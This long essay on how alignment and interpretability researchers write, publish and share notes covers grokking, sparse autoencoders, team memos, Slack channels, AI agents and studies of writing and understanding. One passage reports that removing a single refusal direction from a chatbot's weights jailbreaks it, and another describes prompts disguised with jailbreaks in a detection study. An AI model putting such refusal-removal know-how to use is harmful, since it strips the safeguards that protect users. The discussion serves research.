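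Nanda published this as a blog post with a notebook of code and interactive charts, and stated how confident he was in each of the main parts. He felt "pretty confident" that he had fully worked out this network. He was much less sure why grokking happens, and warned that his explanation "could easily be totally wrong". Readers argued about it in the comments, and one made a detailed case that the sudden improvement was an artefact of a particular training algorithm, then withdrew it in January 2023 after finding it rested on a false assumption.

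*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, by Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues, appeared at ICLR 2023, a leading machine learning conference, after heavy revision. Nanda found peer review tedious, but he says that going through it made the writing, ideas and experiments much better and clearer, largely because of Chan's skill. Some of the more interesting speculation also ended up in an appendix as a result. He thinks going viral on Twitter did much more than the conference to make people aware of the work.

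Later researchers found another way for a network to do modular addition. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe a 2023 study that found networks that average two points on a circle instead of adding two angles. Averaging became known as the "pizza" method and adding angles as the "clock" method, and some networks use both. McCracken and colleagues argue that both are versions of a more general procedure, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates and the network chooses the number the sets have in common.

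*Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) describes the 2023 study as a refinement of Nanda's conclusion, which seems fair. Nanda had claimed in the post to explain one network, and his account of it has held up. In a later review, he complains that people take too much interest in the particular algorithm. He thinks the main achievement was showing that anyone could recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network at all.

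In a follow-up project, Nanda and others proposed a general method that networks might use for a whole family of similar tasks, including combining ways to reorder a list. He had worked out the method before the key experiments, and he felt very confident when the results fitted. Other researchers then found that networks trained on the reordering task were doing something different. Nanda gives this as an example, in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, of a complex prediction that came true for the wrong reasons.

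This is a problem for anyone who drafts early. The usual protection against an attractive story is to state it in advance and test it. Nanda did that, but other people caught the mistake by studying the same networks with a different explanation in mind. A team could try to imitate this by asking one member to outline the best rival paper they can from the same data.

### The sparse autoencoder report of December 2022

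Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge had less finished results when they posted *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* in December 2022, and they called the post an interim research report. They worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company with a policy of publishing quick, scrappy results.

It concerned a basic difficulty in interpretability. A network seems to represent more features, such as "this text is in French" or "this is a legal document", than it has neurons. It can do this if each feature has its own direction in the space of activations and the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. A single neuron then responds to several unrelated features, so looking at neurons one at a time is confusing.

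A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the features. It rebuilds each set of activations by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary that it learns. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

reconstruction error + α × (sum of the sizes of the coefficients)

The coefficients are the amounts of each direction the autoencoder uses. A larger α pushes more of them to zero, so the autoencoder uses fewer directions.

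The team first tried this on synthetic data with twice as many features as dimensions. Because they had created the features themselves, they could check whether the autoencoder found them. The autoencoder found almost all of them for a fairly wide range of α. This slightly surprised the team, who had thought it might reconstruct the data well using the wrong directions.

The results on a small language model were much less clear. Nobody knew its true features, so the team looked for indirect signs of success, such as whether dictionaries of different sizes contained similar directions. These signs looked so different from those in the invented data that the team couldn't tell whether the method had worked. The team published anyway so that others could start using the method, and left out the code to save time.

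On 30 April 2023 the team posted more promising results from an even smaller model. On 2 June other researchers published *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, which replicated the results on invented data and included open code, because Conjecture's was proprietary. That autumn, a group supervised by Sharkey and a group at Anthropic both published papers that used sparse autoencoders on language models. The method became very popular, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that researchers scaled it to models including Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemma 2.

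Looking back, Sharkey guessed that the report had saved this line of research between 0.1 months (about three days) and 4 months. He was pleased that two groups had been able to explore the method in parallel. But he regretted dividing the penalty on the coefficients by the size of the dictionary, which made good settings harder to find until a colleague noticed. He also regretted giving a very tentative estimate that a model with 256 dimensions might have more than 100,000 features. The estimate came with warnings, but he got the impression that many people read too much into it.

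Sharkey wrote in his review that the penalty probably makes autoencoders underestimate the coefficients, and a reader tested this on the simplest case they could think of. Suppose an autoencoder with one feature has to reproduce the number 2, and the loss for a positive guess x is (x − 2)² + x. The correct answer has a loss of 2, but a guess of 1.5 has a loss of 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75, which is the lowest possible, so training would push the autoencoder towards 1.5. Until then, the reader had thought this kind of penalty was exactly what the task needed.

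### What Google DeepMind found in 2025

By 2025 many researchers had spent years on sparse autoencoders, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to know whether the method was useful. They reasoned that if it was ever going to help with ambitious tasks, it should already make some ordinary task easier. They chose the task of detecting prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. To make this harder, they disguised some prompts with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules, and kept certain jailbreaks out of the training data.

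They compared the autoencoders with linear probes, simple formulas trained directly on the model's activations. The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A probe that used one direction from an autoencoder's dictionary couldn't even fit the training examples. A probe that used about 20 directions did well on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

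The autoencoders did help the team debug its data by revealing accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as brackets at the end of a prompt. The team removed these differences before the comparison. This may have helped the linear probes, which could otherwise have learned to detect brackets.

The team set aside basic research on autoencoders and speculated that the field had put too much effort into them, though it still expected them to be useful for exploring mysterious behaviour. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found that simple methods could match autoencoders on tasks where autoencoders had first looked promising. The two studies share two authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, so they are not entirely independent.

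This affects how much the interim report was worth, though it doesn't contradict what the report showed on invented data. Saving four months is a much smaller benefit if the method turns out to be just another tool than if it turns out to be important. The report may also have attracted people who would otherwise have worked on something better. Sharkey's estimate doesn't cover that possibility, which would be very hard to measure. His review had already warned that autoencoders probably don't find the features most relevant to how a network works.

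### Where researchers publish notes

Smith and colleagues didn't think their results were a good fit for a paper, so they published them as a list of "snippets". Their team had used this format in April 2024 for *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, which covered work that "didn't yet meet our bar for a paper". The update included early steps in larger projects, small investigations, replications and negative results, and the team expected its readers to be mostly other interpretability researchers.

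Regular updates from Anthropic's interpretability team inspired the format. The team asks readers to treat these updates like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* publishes research notes and early findings that the company thinks don't warrant a full paper. OpenAI has an alignment blog for shorter, more informal pieces, and METR, which evaluates AI models, publishes notes separately from its main reports.

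These outlets make it easier to publish a failed experiment, which might otherwise stay in a log. But readers can't tell from the word "note" whether a team spent a day or three months on the work, or whether anyone repeated the main experiment. The team could state both in two sentences. Nanda's habit of rating each part separately is even better, because one post can contain both a result he has checked several ways and a theory he thought of last week.

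### When to hold results back

Polishing a write-up takes the author time, but an unpolished one takes longer to read, and there are usually more readers than authors. Suppose a rough note saves its author two weeks, or 80 hours, and takes each of 200 readers an extra half hour to understand. The readers lose 100 hours in total. The note may still be worth publishing quickly if it stops several of them from repeating a failed experiment. But if the main problem is that nobody can follow the charts, the author should spend another afternoon fixing them.

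Mistakes are harder to deal with, because people who see a claim may never see the correction. Kantamneni and colleagues posted about their work on autoencoders a few months before their paper. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they said that their results were now "substantially more negative", and that autoencoders did not consistently beat simpler methods in difficult conditions. They put this near the top and mentioned the earlier post, which is about as much as authors can do.

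Negative results often aren't exciting enough for a team to spend a month turning them into a paper, so they may go unreported unless the team shares a rough note. For a surprising positive result, it makes sense to wait at least until someone has repeated the key experiment. Publishing an exciting explanation can also make it more embarrassing to abandon, which is another reason to keep the first outline private.

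Some results could help people misuse AI models, and authors can't take them back after posting them. Nanda and colleagues found that a single direction in a chatbot's activations controls whether it refuses requests, and that removing this direction from the weights easily jailbreaks the model. Nanda notes that people already knew how to jailbreak such models easily by training them further, which suggests that publishing the finding added little to what an attacker could do.

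A team that finds a new attack on a system people are using can't assume that an early write-up is safe to share. It should compare the attack with existing ones and ask somebody outside the project to check the comparison, even if it only plans to post a short note. If the team and the reviewer disagree about the danger, the team can show the draft privately to the system's developer and wait until the developer has had time to fix the problem before deciding whether to publish.

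## Shared documents and memos in research teams

On a small project, a few sentences a day are enough to show everyone what the others are doing. Ethan Perez wrote *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* mainly with junior researchers in mind, and it sets out the rules he follows by default on projects he supervises outside Anthropic. Each project has its own channel in Slack, a workplace chat program, and everyone posts their messages about the project there.

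### Daily updates and weekly meetings

After each full day of work, a researcher posts what they did last and how it went, what they will do next, and anything that is blocking or worrying them. A member of the imagined chatbot team might post this:

> I rewrote the 100 customer-style requests to sound less friendly and ran them again on the same version of the chatbot as run 11. I counted 15 refusals by hand, up from 12. Next, I'll get someone who hasn't seen the results to rate how harmful both wordings sound. I'm blocked on whether "I'd rather not, but here's how" is a refusal. I counted two of those.

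The last line matters most. Without those two replies the total is 13, and there is almost no increase to explain.

Much of the message repeats things a close colleague already knows. Perez asks for this because he supervises many projects and forgets the details, and because some readers weren't there when the team planned the experiment. One or two missing details can make a result impossible to interpret, and he might not see the clarification for another 12 hours. "I counted by hand" is one such detail, because the team's script once mistook the answer "B" for a refusal.

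Perez doesn't promise to reply, and he may take up to a week to answer a message. He skims the daily updates to see whether someone is stuck or working on something unnecessary. Without them, he would mostly find out at the weekly meeting, when the researcher might already have lost several days. He is happy for more experienced people to skip them.

For the weekly meeting, he wants plots or tables, a list of questions, and a ranked list of next steps. The others at the meeting know less about the project than the person running the experiments, so they find it easier to reorder a list than to write one. He also suggests putting the most important points first, because groups tend to spend too long on the early items.

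This writing is supposed to speed up the experiments. In Perez's rough breakdown of what makes a strong collaborator, getting ideas to work quickly counts for 70% and communicating clearly for 5%. Elsewhere, the breakdown lists writing a document as one way to help a team that has lost its direction. The updates don't replace talking, either. One researcher Perez supervised commented that his collaborators routinely book too few meetings with him.

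Perez prefers people to present results as slides, which he finds easier to follow than speech alone or a text-heavy document, though he says this varies between supervisors. By contrast, Jeff Bezos told Amazon shareholders in his 2017 letter that the company doesn't use slides and starts meetings with everyone silently reading a six-page memo. He has explained elsewhere that busy executives would otherwise pretend to have read it.

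These rules suit different meetings. People at Perez's weekly meeting have usually followed the project and need to look at a new plot and react to it. A group deciding on an unfamiliar proposal needs to know how its parts fit together, which is easy to leave out of a slide. If a slide lists "Options cause refusals" and "Tests overstate safety" as bullet points, people may not ask whether the second follows from the first. But Bezos says a good memo may take a week or more to write, while Perez thinks an agenda takes between five minutes and an hour. A research team can't write an Amazon memo every week, so it makes sense to save memos for decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences.

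### A memo about the computing budget

One member of the chatbot team wanted to drop the study of the model's activations. The memo might have begun like this:

> We should use our remaining 600 hours of computing to send the same requests in test style and customer style, and drop the activations study. Our main claim is about what the chatbot does, and activations can't show that. The comparison needs about 500 hours and the study about 300, so we don't have enough for both. The 300 is a guess from one short trial. If the study needed under 100 hours, I'd want to do both.

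A colleague who is travelling reads this the next day and points out that the chatbot will have to answer all those requests for the comparison anyway, so recording the activations at the same time would add only about 60 hours. The total is 560 hours, which means the team can do both.

If the team had held a meeting instead, the colleague would have missed it, and the author might never have mentioned where the 300 came from. In the memo, the author made a definite claim and said which fact would change their mind, so the colleague knew that a cheaper method was worth mentioning.

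The memo also records the team's reasons. If the team gets more computing time in June, anyone who reads the memo can see that a lack of it was the only obstacle to a separate study, and that the team should reconsider one. This works only if somebody adds the outcome at the top, because a new member who found the memo without it would think the team had dropped the activations study altogether.

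Luke Muehlhauser wrote a guide to this kind of writing, *Reasoning Transparency* (2017), for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He recommends opening with a summary of the main conclusions, then showing throughout which considerations matter most to those conclusions, how confident the author is in each major claim, and what supports it. The support might be a careful reading of several studies, a quick skim of one, an expert's opinion, or a vague impression from conversations. Writers often hide that a claim rests on a vague impression, but this is useful for readers to know. Wentworth similarly advises describing how a belief arose, but Muehlhauser puts more emphasis on helping readers of a long document find the part that matters.

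In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy shared a long draft report, in several parts, on when AI might transform the world. It came with a spreadsheet, so readers who disagreed with one of her assumptions could put in their own number and see how the forecast changed. This let people argue about particular assumptions instead of about whether they trusted Cotra. Her median date was around 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040 and published her reasons.

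Few memos need this much work. The memo about the computing budget had one important uncertainty, which the author could explain in a sentence.

### Notebooks and talks at Anthropic

According to Digital Today, Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, said on Lenny's Podcast that every employee at the company has a personal Slack channel, called a "notebook", which other staff can read. People post what they are thinking about and working on, much as they might on X. Avasare mentioned reading notebooks from the research organisation.

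A notebook is something like a research log that other people read. If a researcher writes that they are puzzled by a result, somebody on another team who has seen it before can say so. Wei Dai found the same advantage in public forums, but notebooks offer it without disclosing confidential work outside the company. However, Avasare works on growth, so his account is better evidence that the notebooks exist than that they improve research.

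Chief executive Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he speaks to the whole company for an hour every two weeks from a three- or four-page document (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). He covers three or four topics, such as new models, products, the rest of the industry and geopolitics, and then answers questions. Staff call the talk a "Dario Vision Quest".

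Patel mentioned reports that Amodei also writes many long memos internally. Amodei replied that he wouldn't say he writes essays. Apart from the document for the talk, he has a Slack channel where he posts and comments a lot, often about questions from staff or worries from internal surveys. He said he tries to be direct and avoid "corpo speak".

Most of this is general management. Amodei spends a third or more of his time on the company's culture, and he speaks to everyone at once because messages lose something when they pass through six levels of managers. A team of three researchers doesn't have that problem, and a fortnightly talk like his wouldn't help it choose an experiment.

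Amodei also told Patel about a document that was much closer to research, which he called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It argued that clever new methods matter much less than a few basic factors, including the amount of computing power, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, and a training goal that keeps working at much larger scales. At the time, many researchers treated robotics, reasoning and game playing as separate problems. Amodei said in 2026 that he still held the hypothesis and had seen little that conflicted with it.

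A document like this is valuable because it commits its author to a claim years before anyone can test it properly. But Amodei was relying on memory in the interview. He thought he had listed seven ingredients. He dated the document to 2017 and said that GPT-1 had just come out, although OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018. Perhaps he was thinking of when people inside OpenAI first saw the model. The difference is small, but hindsight bias could also have changed his memory of how confident he was. A reader would want the dated text to judge how good the prediction was.

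### Fewer long documents at OpenAI

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at OpenAI for about a year, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (July 2025) that everything ran on Slack and that he received perhaps ten emails while there. When he arrived and asked about the roadmap for the next quarter, people told him there wasn't one. Small groups started work on ideas without asking permission, and others joined the projects that looked promising.

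French-Owen, who worked on the coding agent Codex, recalled three or four separate prototypes before the company decided to push for a launch. The team then launched it in seven weeks. A memo might have saved some people from building the same thing, but it might also have led a committee to choose one prototype before anybody had tried them all.

Which approach is better depends partly on how serious a mistake would be. When two people can each build a prototype in a few days, doing so is often quicker than getting them to agree. This is increasingly true of alignment experiments that AI agents can run. Building prototypes is a bad way to decide on a training run that will use a team's computing budget for three months. It is also a bad way to decide whether a safety test is good enough, because a poor test may look fine until after the company has relied on it.

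French-Owen was one engineer on one product, and his account doesn't show whether OpenAI would have done better or worse with more memos. Slack messages are also writing, so the contrast with Anthropic is mostly in how much people explain their thinking to colleagues working on other things. Two employees' impressions are a weak basis for measuring that difference.

### The time it takes to read everything

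Suppose everyone in a group writes one 2,000-word memo a week and reads everyone else's at 240 words a minute. Each memo takes a little over eight minutes to read. Each person then spends about 17 minutes a week reading in a team of three, about eight hours in a group of 60, and more than 41 hours in a group of 300, which leaves no time for research in a 40-hour week.

Anthropic long ago grew too large for a human to read every message in every Slack channel, though Drew Bent, who works there, remembers a colleague who used to. In a video from Salesforce, which owns Slack, an Anthropic speaker said the company had 1,600 people and about a thousand channels, and used Claude to summarise them. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO* that the company had 3,500 employees by October 2026.

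The usual solution is to read selectively, which brings back some of the problem that shared documents were meant to solve. A colleague who knows a more efficient way to record activations can only suggest it if they come across the memo. That happens by default among three people, but among 3,500 the author has to guess who might know something useful and ask them by name, and may not know that such a person exists.

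All this writing hasn't reduced the time spent in meetings either. Anthropic studied its own workforce in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). The median employee now spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's report on the study, *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*. The company's growth and its hiring of non-technical staff explain part of the rise, but meeting time also rose 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone.

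Short memos are quicker to read but can leave out too much. Amodei told Patel he worries that someone will bring him a "random half-page memo" and give him two minutes to choose between A and B, that he'll pick B because he has to eat lunch, and that it will turn out to be the most important decision the company ever made. A longer memo wouldn't help if he still had only two minutes. It would help more if the writer said in the first line whether the company could reverse the decision later, so that he could spend his time on the irreversible ones.

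### Senior authors and dissent

Written comments are less useful when people wait to see what the boss thinks. Suppose five colleagues review a memo, and each independently has a 30% chance of noticing a serious flaw. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If the other four read the most senior reviewer's comment first and agree with it, the chance falls to 30%, because only one person has really reviewed the memo, even though it has five comments.

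A few of Amazon's habits might reduce this. Its memos traditionally don't carry their authors' names, because they come from the whole team. Bezos told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2023 that in meetings he likes the most junior person to speak first, and that he speaks last. A research team could also ask people to write their comments before reading anyone else's, which takes no extra time. All of these practices work less well when everyone knows that the chief executive wrote the document.

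Anthropic's defence is that it welcomes disagreement. According to Digital Today, Avasare encourages staff to "argue with Dario", and they do so openly on Slack. Bent says dissenting documents and posts often get the most praise. If that is true, junior researchers have a reason to write down their objections.

But people can see only the objections that colleagues chose to post. Both accounts come from people who worked at Anthropic, and someone who found it hard to disagree might have said less or left. Quiroz-Gutierrez compares Amodei's style with the "radical transparency" of Bridgewater, the investment firm Ray Dalio founded, and notes that critics think such openness can make employees more closed off. A list of decisions that junior people's memos had reversed would be more convincing evidence.

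People who share an assumption may also fail to notice it, even when they are free to argue. Amodei told Patel that everyone at Anthropic is "on the same page about the mission" and debates how best to accomplish it. A company needs some agreement like this to get anything done, but it makes staff more likely to write memos about which safety method to use or which model to release than about whether the company should be building such models at all. Even many comments from people who joined because they accepted the company's answer to that last question won't test the answer very well.

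It helps to give a draft to someone who doesn't share the assumption and ask what they would need to believe to accept the conclusion. In the chatbot team, this could be a colleague who thinks safety tests are a waste of time. For a company's main strategy, the useful critics are often outside the company.

### Private documents

If an internal memo contains a mistake about how to test a model, outsiders can't point it out, and if the memo is right, they can't learn from it. French-Owen thought that OpenAI did more safety work than people gave it credit for, but that it hadn't published most of that work and should publish more. Most of the entries in ARC's public contest repeated ideas ARC already had, but it couldn't have known that without asking.

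Amodei has a reasonable argument for keeping some writing private. He can acknowledge problems plainly to colleagues he trusts, but in public he has to write defensively because many readers will interpret him in bad faith. Requiring every memo to be public would probably make memos blander. Publishing a cleaned-up version later avoids some of this, although the author then decides which doubts to leave out.

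Private documents don't always stay private. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote a 52-page memo to the independent directors making a case against the chief executive, Sam Altman. He sent it as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak, but in October 2025 he testified about it in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Much of the memo's evidence consisted of screenshots from one colleague, Mira Murati, and Musk's lawyer could go through the claims asking how Sutskever knew each one. It would have been better if someone had asked those questions before the board acted.

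The same lawsuit made public parts of a private journal that another co-founder, Greg Brockman, kept in 2017. Musk's side used the entries as evidence of what Brockman had intended, and OpenAI replied that Musk's side had left out the context. Whichever side is right, writing used for thinking can be misread later because it includes options that the writer went on to reject. A stranger reading one page years later may not be able to tell whether the writer was considering an option or planning to carry it out.

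Some companies write less because their documents could become evidence in a lawsuit. In a 2024 antitrust ruling on Google's search business, Judge Amit Mehta described how the company had trained employees to avoid certain words in writing and had let many of its chats be deleted automatically after a day. The same caution would be worse in alignment research, because colleagues badly need to read sentences like "I don't think this model is safe to release," even if a company's lawyers would hate to see them in court.

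### AI agents that read and write in team channels

AI agents have given companies a new reason to put everything in writing. Anthropic lets people tag Claude in a Slack conversation and give it a task, as they would a colleague. In Anthropic's study, Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026 agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. An agent has no access to what people agreed over lunch, so the study, as quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, describes work in unlogged meetings and direct messages as "invisible, confusing, and discouraged".

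Jaime DeLanghe, Slack's chief product officer, gives similar advice in Anthropic's *Turning conversation into knowledge*. She recommends making channels public within the company unless there is a reason not to, because "a private channel is a blind spot" for any agent that reports on the work. She also suggests asking agents to reconstruct why the team made a decision and what has changed since. She has a commercial interest in people using Slack, and Anthropic has one in people using Claude. But she also admits that, in Slack's early research, conversation sat there without turning into knowledge, and people kept repeating themselves.

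A new member of the chatbot project could ask an agent why there was no separate activations study and get the memo, the colleague's reply and the 60-hour figure in a minute or two. Without the agent, they would have to know that the memo existed to look for it.

The agent can also find outdated information. In *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable*, Financial Times columnist Sarah O'Connor (2026) describes an old document at Anthropic that named an employee as a contact for Claude merchandise. The employee's job had changed, but agents kept sending them requests for T-shirts and mugs.

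The research version of this mistake would be harder to spot. According to notes for an episode of Chain of Thought, a podcast about AI agents, Slack is an accidental store of knowledge that ranks recent and popular messages above correct ones. Five people might have replied excitedly when the chatbot team first found 31 refusals, while the correction to 22 might have got a single thumbs-up. An agent that looks for the most discussed result could easily report 31, and anyone who knew about the correction would have to read carefully to notice the error.

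Agents miss things too. In *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026), a member of Anthropic's operations staff asked Claude to collect every product problem that large customers had reported in a week. After about 50 minutes, it listed 23 open problems and 14 resolved ones. When she asked it to check its work, it found 15 more. If all 15 were real, the first list had included at most 37 of 52 problems, or about 71%. She estimated that the job would have taken at least a week by hand, so the list was still useful. But anyone who relied on the first version to conclude that a problem had never come up would have had a good chance of being wrong.

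The reading load gets even heavier when agents write too. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. *Confessions of an Unrepentant Slop Snob* (Majors, 2026) describes a company where half the staff were furious about twenty-page documents that should have been five bullet points and that the sender sometimes hadn't read. The other half were equally annoyed with colleagues who sent documents full of errors that a quick AI check would have caught, and Majors had been on both sides.

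The two complaints are compatible. Looking for errors in a memo that a researcher wrote themselves is probably one of the best uses of an agent in a team channel. Having the agent write a long memo that nobody on the team has thought through is much less helpful. If the travelling colleague asks where the 300 hours came from, the author should be able to answer without asking the agent.

People also seem to mind who is asking. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's president Greg Brockman as saying that staff really dislike it when a coworker's ChatGPT contacts them on Slack for help with a task, but would happily do the same work if the coworker asked. A team that relies on colleagues to comment on memos should probably have a person make the request.

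The essayist benn, in *Why Cowork can't work*, takes this further and imagines an office where people type their ideas into a system and ask it questions, without reading one another's documents. That might be fine for finding last month's sales figures, but the memo about computing hours worked because a colleague read the whole argument and knew something that wasn't in any channel. If the colleague had only asked an agent whether the memo affected their own tasks, they might never have seen the guess they could correct.

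O'Connor has a different worry about writing for machines. Journalists at the Financial Times can draft articles in the publishing system, where editors can watch, or write elsewhere and paste them in. She always writes elsewhere because she hates feeling that someone is looking over her shoulder. She cites the researcher Ethan Bernstein, who found that too much transparency at work makes people hold back and experiment less. In his best-known experiment, at a phone factory in China, putting curtains around some production lines raised their output by 10–15%, apparently because workers could try better methods without managers watching. Assembling phones is very different from alignment research, but a researcher with a strange idea may also want privacy to work on it.

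DeLanghe expects private conversations to continue even if a company insists on recording everything. The agents' information about the company would then become increasingly inaccurate, and nobody would know exactly which parts were wrong. She also thinks people move to direct messages mostly because they are uncomfortable showing unfinished work. Her solution is for colleagues to be kind about rough drafts.

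That is good advice, but a company can't guarantee it, and it is a lot to ask people to work out what they think in a permanent record that managers, lawyers and agents can search. Research teams could let people keep first drafts private and require them to post only what others depend on, such as results, corrections and the reasons for a decision. When a result turns out to be wrong, whoever notices the mistake should edit the original message, because an agent or a new colleague is most likely to find that one.

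## What experiments show about writing and understanding

Lamport claimed in print that people who haven't explained something in writing don't know whether they really understand it. Psychologists have tested a closely related claim using zips and can openers.

### Explaining how a zip works

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published the experiments in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Rozenblit and Keil taught people to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. People then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zip. For four of these, they wrote out how the thing works, step by step, with each step causing the next. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

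People rated their understanding lower once they had tried to explain how something worked. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Their first experiment had only 16 participants, all graduate students at Yale, but other researchers have since found the illusion in children and in adult experts.

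"The chatbot refuses because the request looks like a test" is also a claim about a mechanism. A member of the imagined team who feels sure of it could try to write down each step between the prompt and the refusal, and might well get stuck on the second step.

The reason for the fall is less certain. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion, so some of the effect may be general modesty rather than the discovery of a particular gap. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work. Someone who can pair a phone with a speaker may say they know how Bluetooth works without knowing anything about radio waves. The same confusion can arise with research tools, since a person can run a sparse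 autoencoder on a new model without having considered what its penalty does to the coefficients.

Keil (2010) says in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that most people overestimate their own understanding and that, on recent views, scientists may not be so different. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that the problem could get worse as search engines and AI make answers easier to get, because people may feel they already know whatever they could look up. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends preregistration and formal models to expose such illusions. These are arguments rather than experiments, though both of Heck's remedies make scientists write something down exactly.

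The zip experiments support Lamport's claim that writing is a check, but the lower ratings don't show that people who fail the check go on to learn anything.

### What happens when students explain things to themselves

There is much more evidence on learning. *Inducing self-explanation* (Bisra, 2020) includes a meta-analysis of 69 comparisons involving 5,917 people, which Bisra and colleagues first published in 2018. In each comparison, researchers prompted some learners to explain new material to themselves while studying or solving problems, and gave others no such prompt. The explanations were usually written, according to *The Psychologist*.

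The average effect was g = 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.65. Here g is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread:

g = (average with prompts − average without) ÷ standard deviation

On a test with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, an effect of 0.55 standard deviations would raise the average to 65.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the average prompted student outscores about 71% of the unprompted ones. But if you pick one student at random from each group, the prompted student scores higher only about 65% of the time. An effect of this size is well worth having, but it's hard to notice in one person, which is a reason not to rely much on anyone's impression of whether their own writing habit works.

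The size of the benefit depends a lot on what the other students were doing.

| What the comparison group did | Number of comparisons | Effect (g) | Share of that group outscored by the average self-explainer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing beyond the basic task | 41 | 0.67 | 75% |
| Received a ready-made explanation | 6 | 0.35 | 64% |
| Used another study technique | 7 | 0.30 | 62% |

(The other 15 comparisons mixed these.) The bottom rows are the relevant ones for a researcher, who could use the hour it takes to write a memo to read outputs or run an experiment instead. Writing has to be better than the next best use of that time, and the evidence that it is better is weaker, and there is less of it.

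Explaining also takes longer. In one study that Bisra describes, 13- and 14-year-olds who explained each line of a text about the circulatory system learned more than those who read each line twice, but they spent almost twice as long on it. Only five of the 69 comparisons reported equal time for both groups, and 47 didn't report enough about time to classify. The average effect was 0.41 in the five with equal time and 0.72 in the 16 where the explainers took longer, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In another study, children who used the extra time to practise more problems did about as well as those who explained.

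The benefit of writing depends on what people are asked to write. Bisra describes an experiment in which college students learned about the heart and blood vessels from pictures and animations. Some got questions such as "Could you explain how the blood vessels work?" with a box for the answer, while others got an empty box for notes. The first group did better on a 20-question test. Prompts that asked people to explain their own planning or performance had an average effect of only 0.19 across three studies, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. That is a little discouraging for a research log that mostly describes how the week went, though three studies is very few.

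Bisra also ran an online experiment with 126 people who read explanatory texts. General prompts to explain, which didn't mention the content, led to better short answers than specific prompts or no prompts. If this holds up elsewhere, a team may do better with a simple instruction to explain the result than with a template of 15 detailed questions. But I wouldn't redesign a template based on this experiment, since the advantage appeared on only one type of test question.

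It is also unclear how long the gains last. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017) found small to moderate improvements immediately after the exercise, but much more limited evidence of improvements in classrooms or after a delay.

### Writing about school subjects

Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay (2020), in *The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics*, combined 56 experiments with pupils in grades 1 to 12 in which one group's lessons included writing about the subject. The average effect was 0.30 standard deviations, or three points on a test with a standard deviation of 10. The average pupil who wrote would outscore about 62% of those who didn't. They left out studies whose comparison group also wrote to learn, unless the writing group did more of it, so the figure compares writing with little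 or no writing.

The effect barely varied by subject. A table in Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning through Writing* (2023) gives 0.31 for science and 0.32 for mathematics. Its figures don't establish that arguing teaches more than describing. The estimate for argumentative texts is 0.42, based on seven studies, with a confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.67. For informational texts it is 0.34, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.60. Graham and colleagues found no reliable difference between kinds of writing activity.

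### Setting down old ideas and forming new ones

A pupil who writes about photosynthesis is learning something the teacher already understands. People who draft arguments to find out what they think want more than this. They hope to finish with an idea they didn't have when they began.

The psychologist David Galbraith distinguishes two processes in writing. In one, the writer retrieves ideas they already have and arranges them to suit a goal and a reader. In the other, which Galbraith calls knowledge-constituting, the writer forms new ideas through a series of corrections. They write a sentence, find that it doesn't quite say what they think, and write another to make up the difference.

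In an early test of this, published in 1992, Galbraith had students list their ideas on a topic before and after writing, and rate how much they knew about it. He also measured self-monitoring, the tendency to adjust how one comes across to an audience. High self-monitors came up with more new ideas after making notes, and low self-monitors after writing a full essay. New ideas went along with a sense of knowing more only among the low self-monitors. So coming up with new ideas doesn't necessarily mean understanding the topic better, and someone who writes the first draft with a supervisor in mind may be mostly retrieving ideas from memory.

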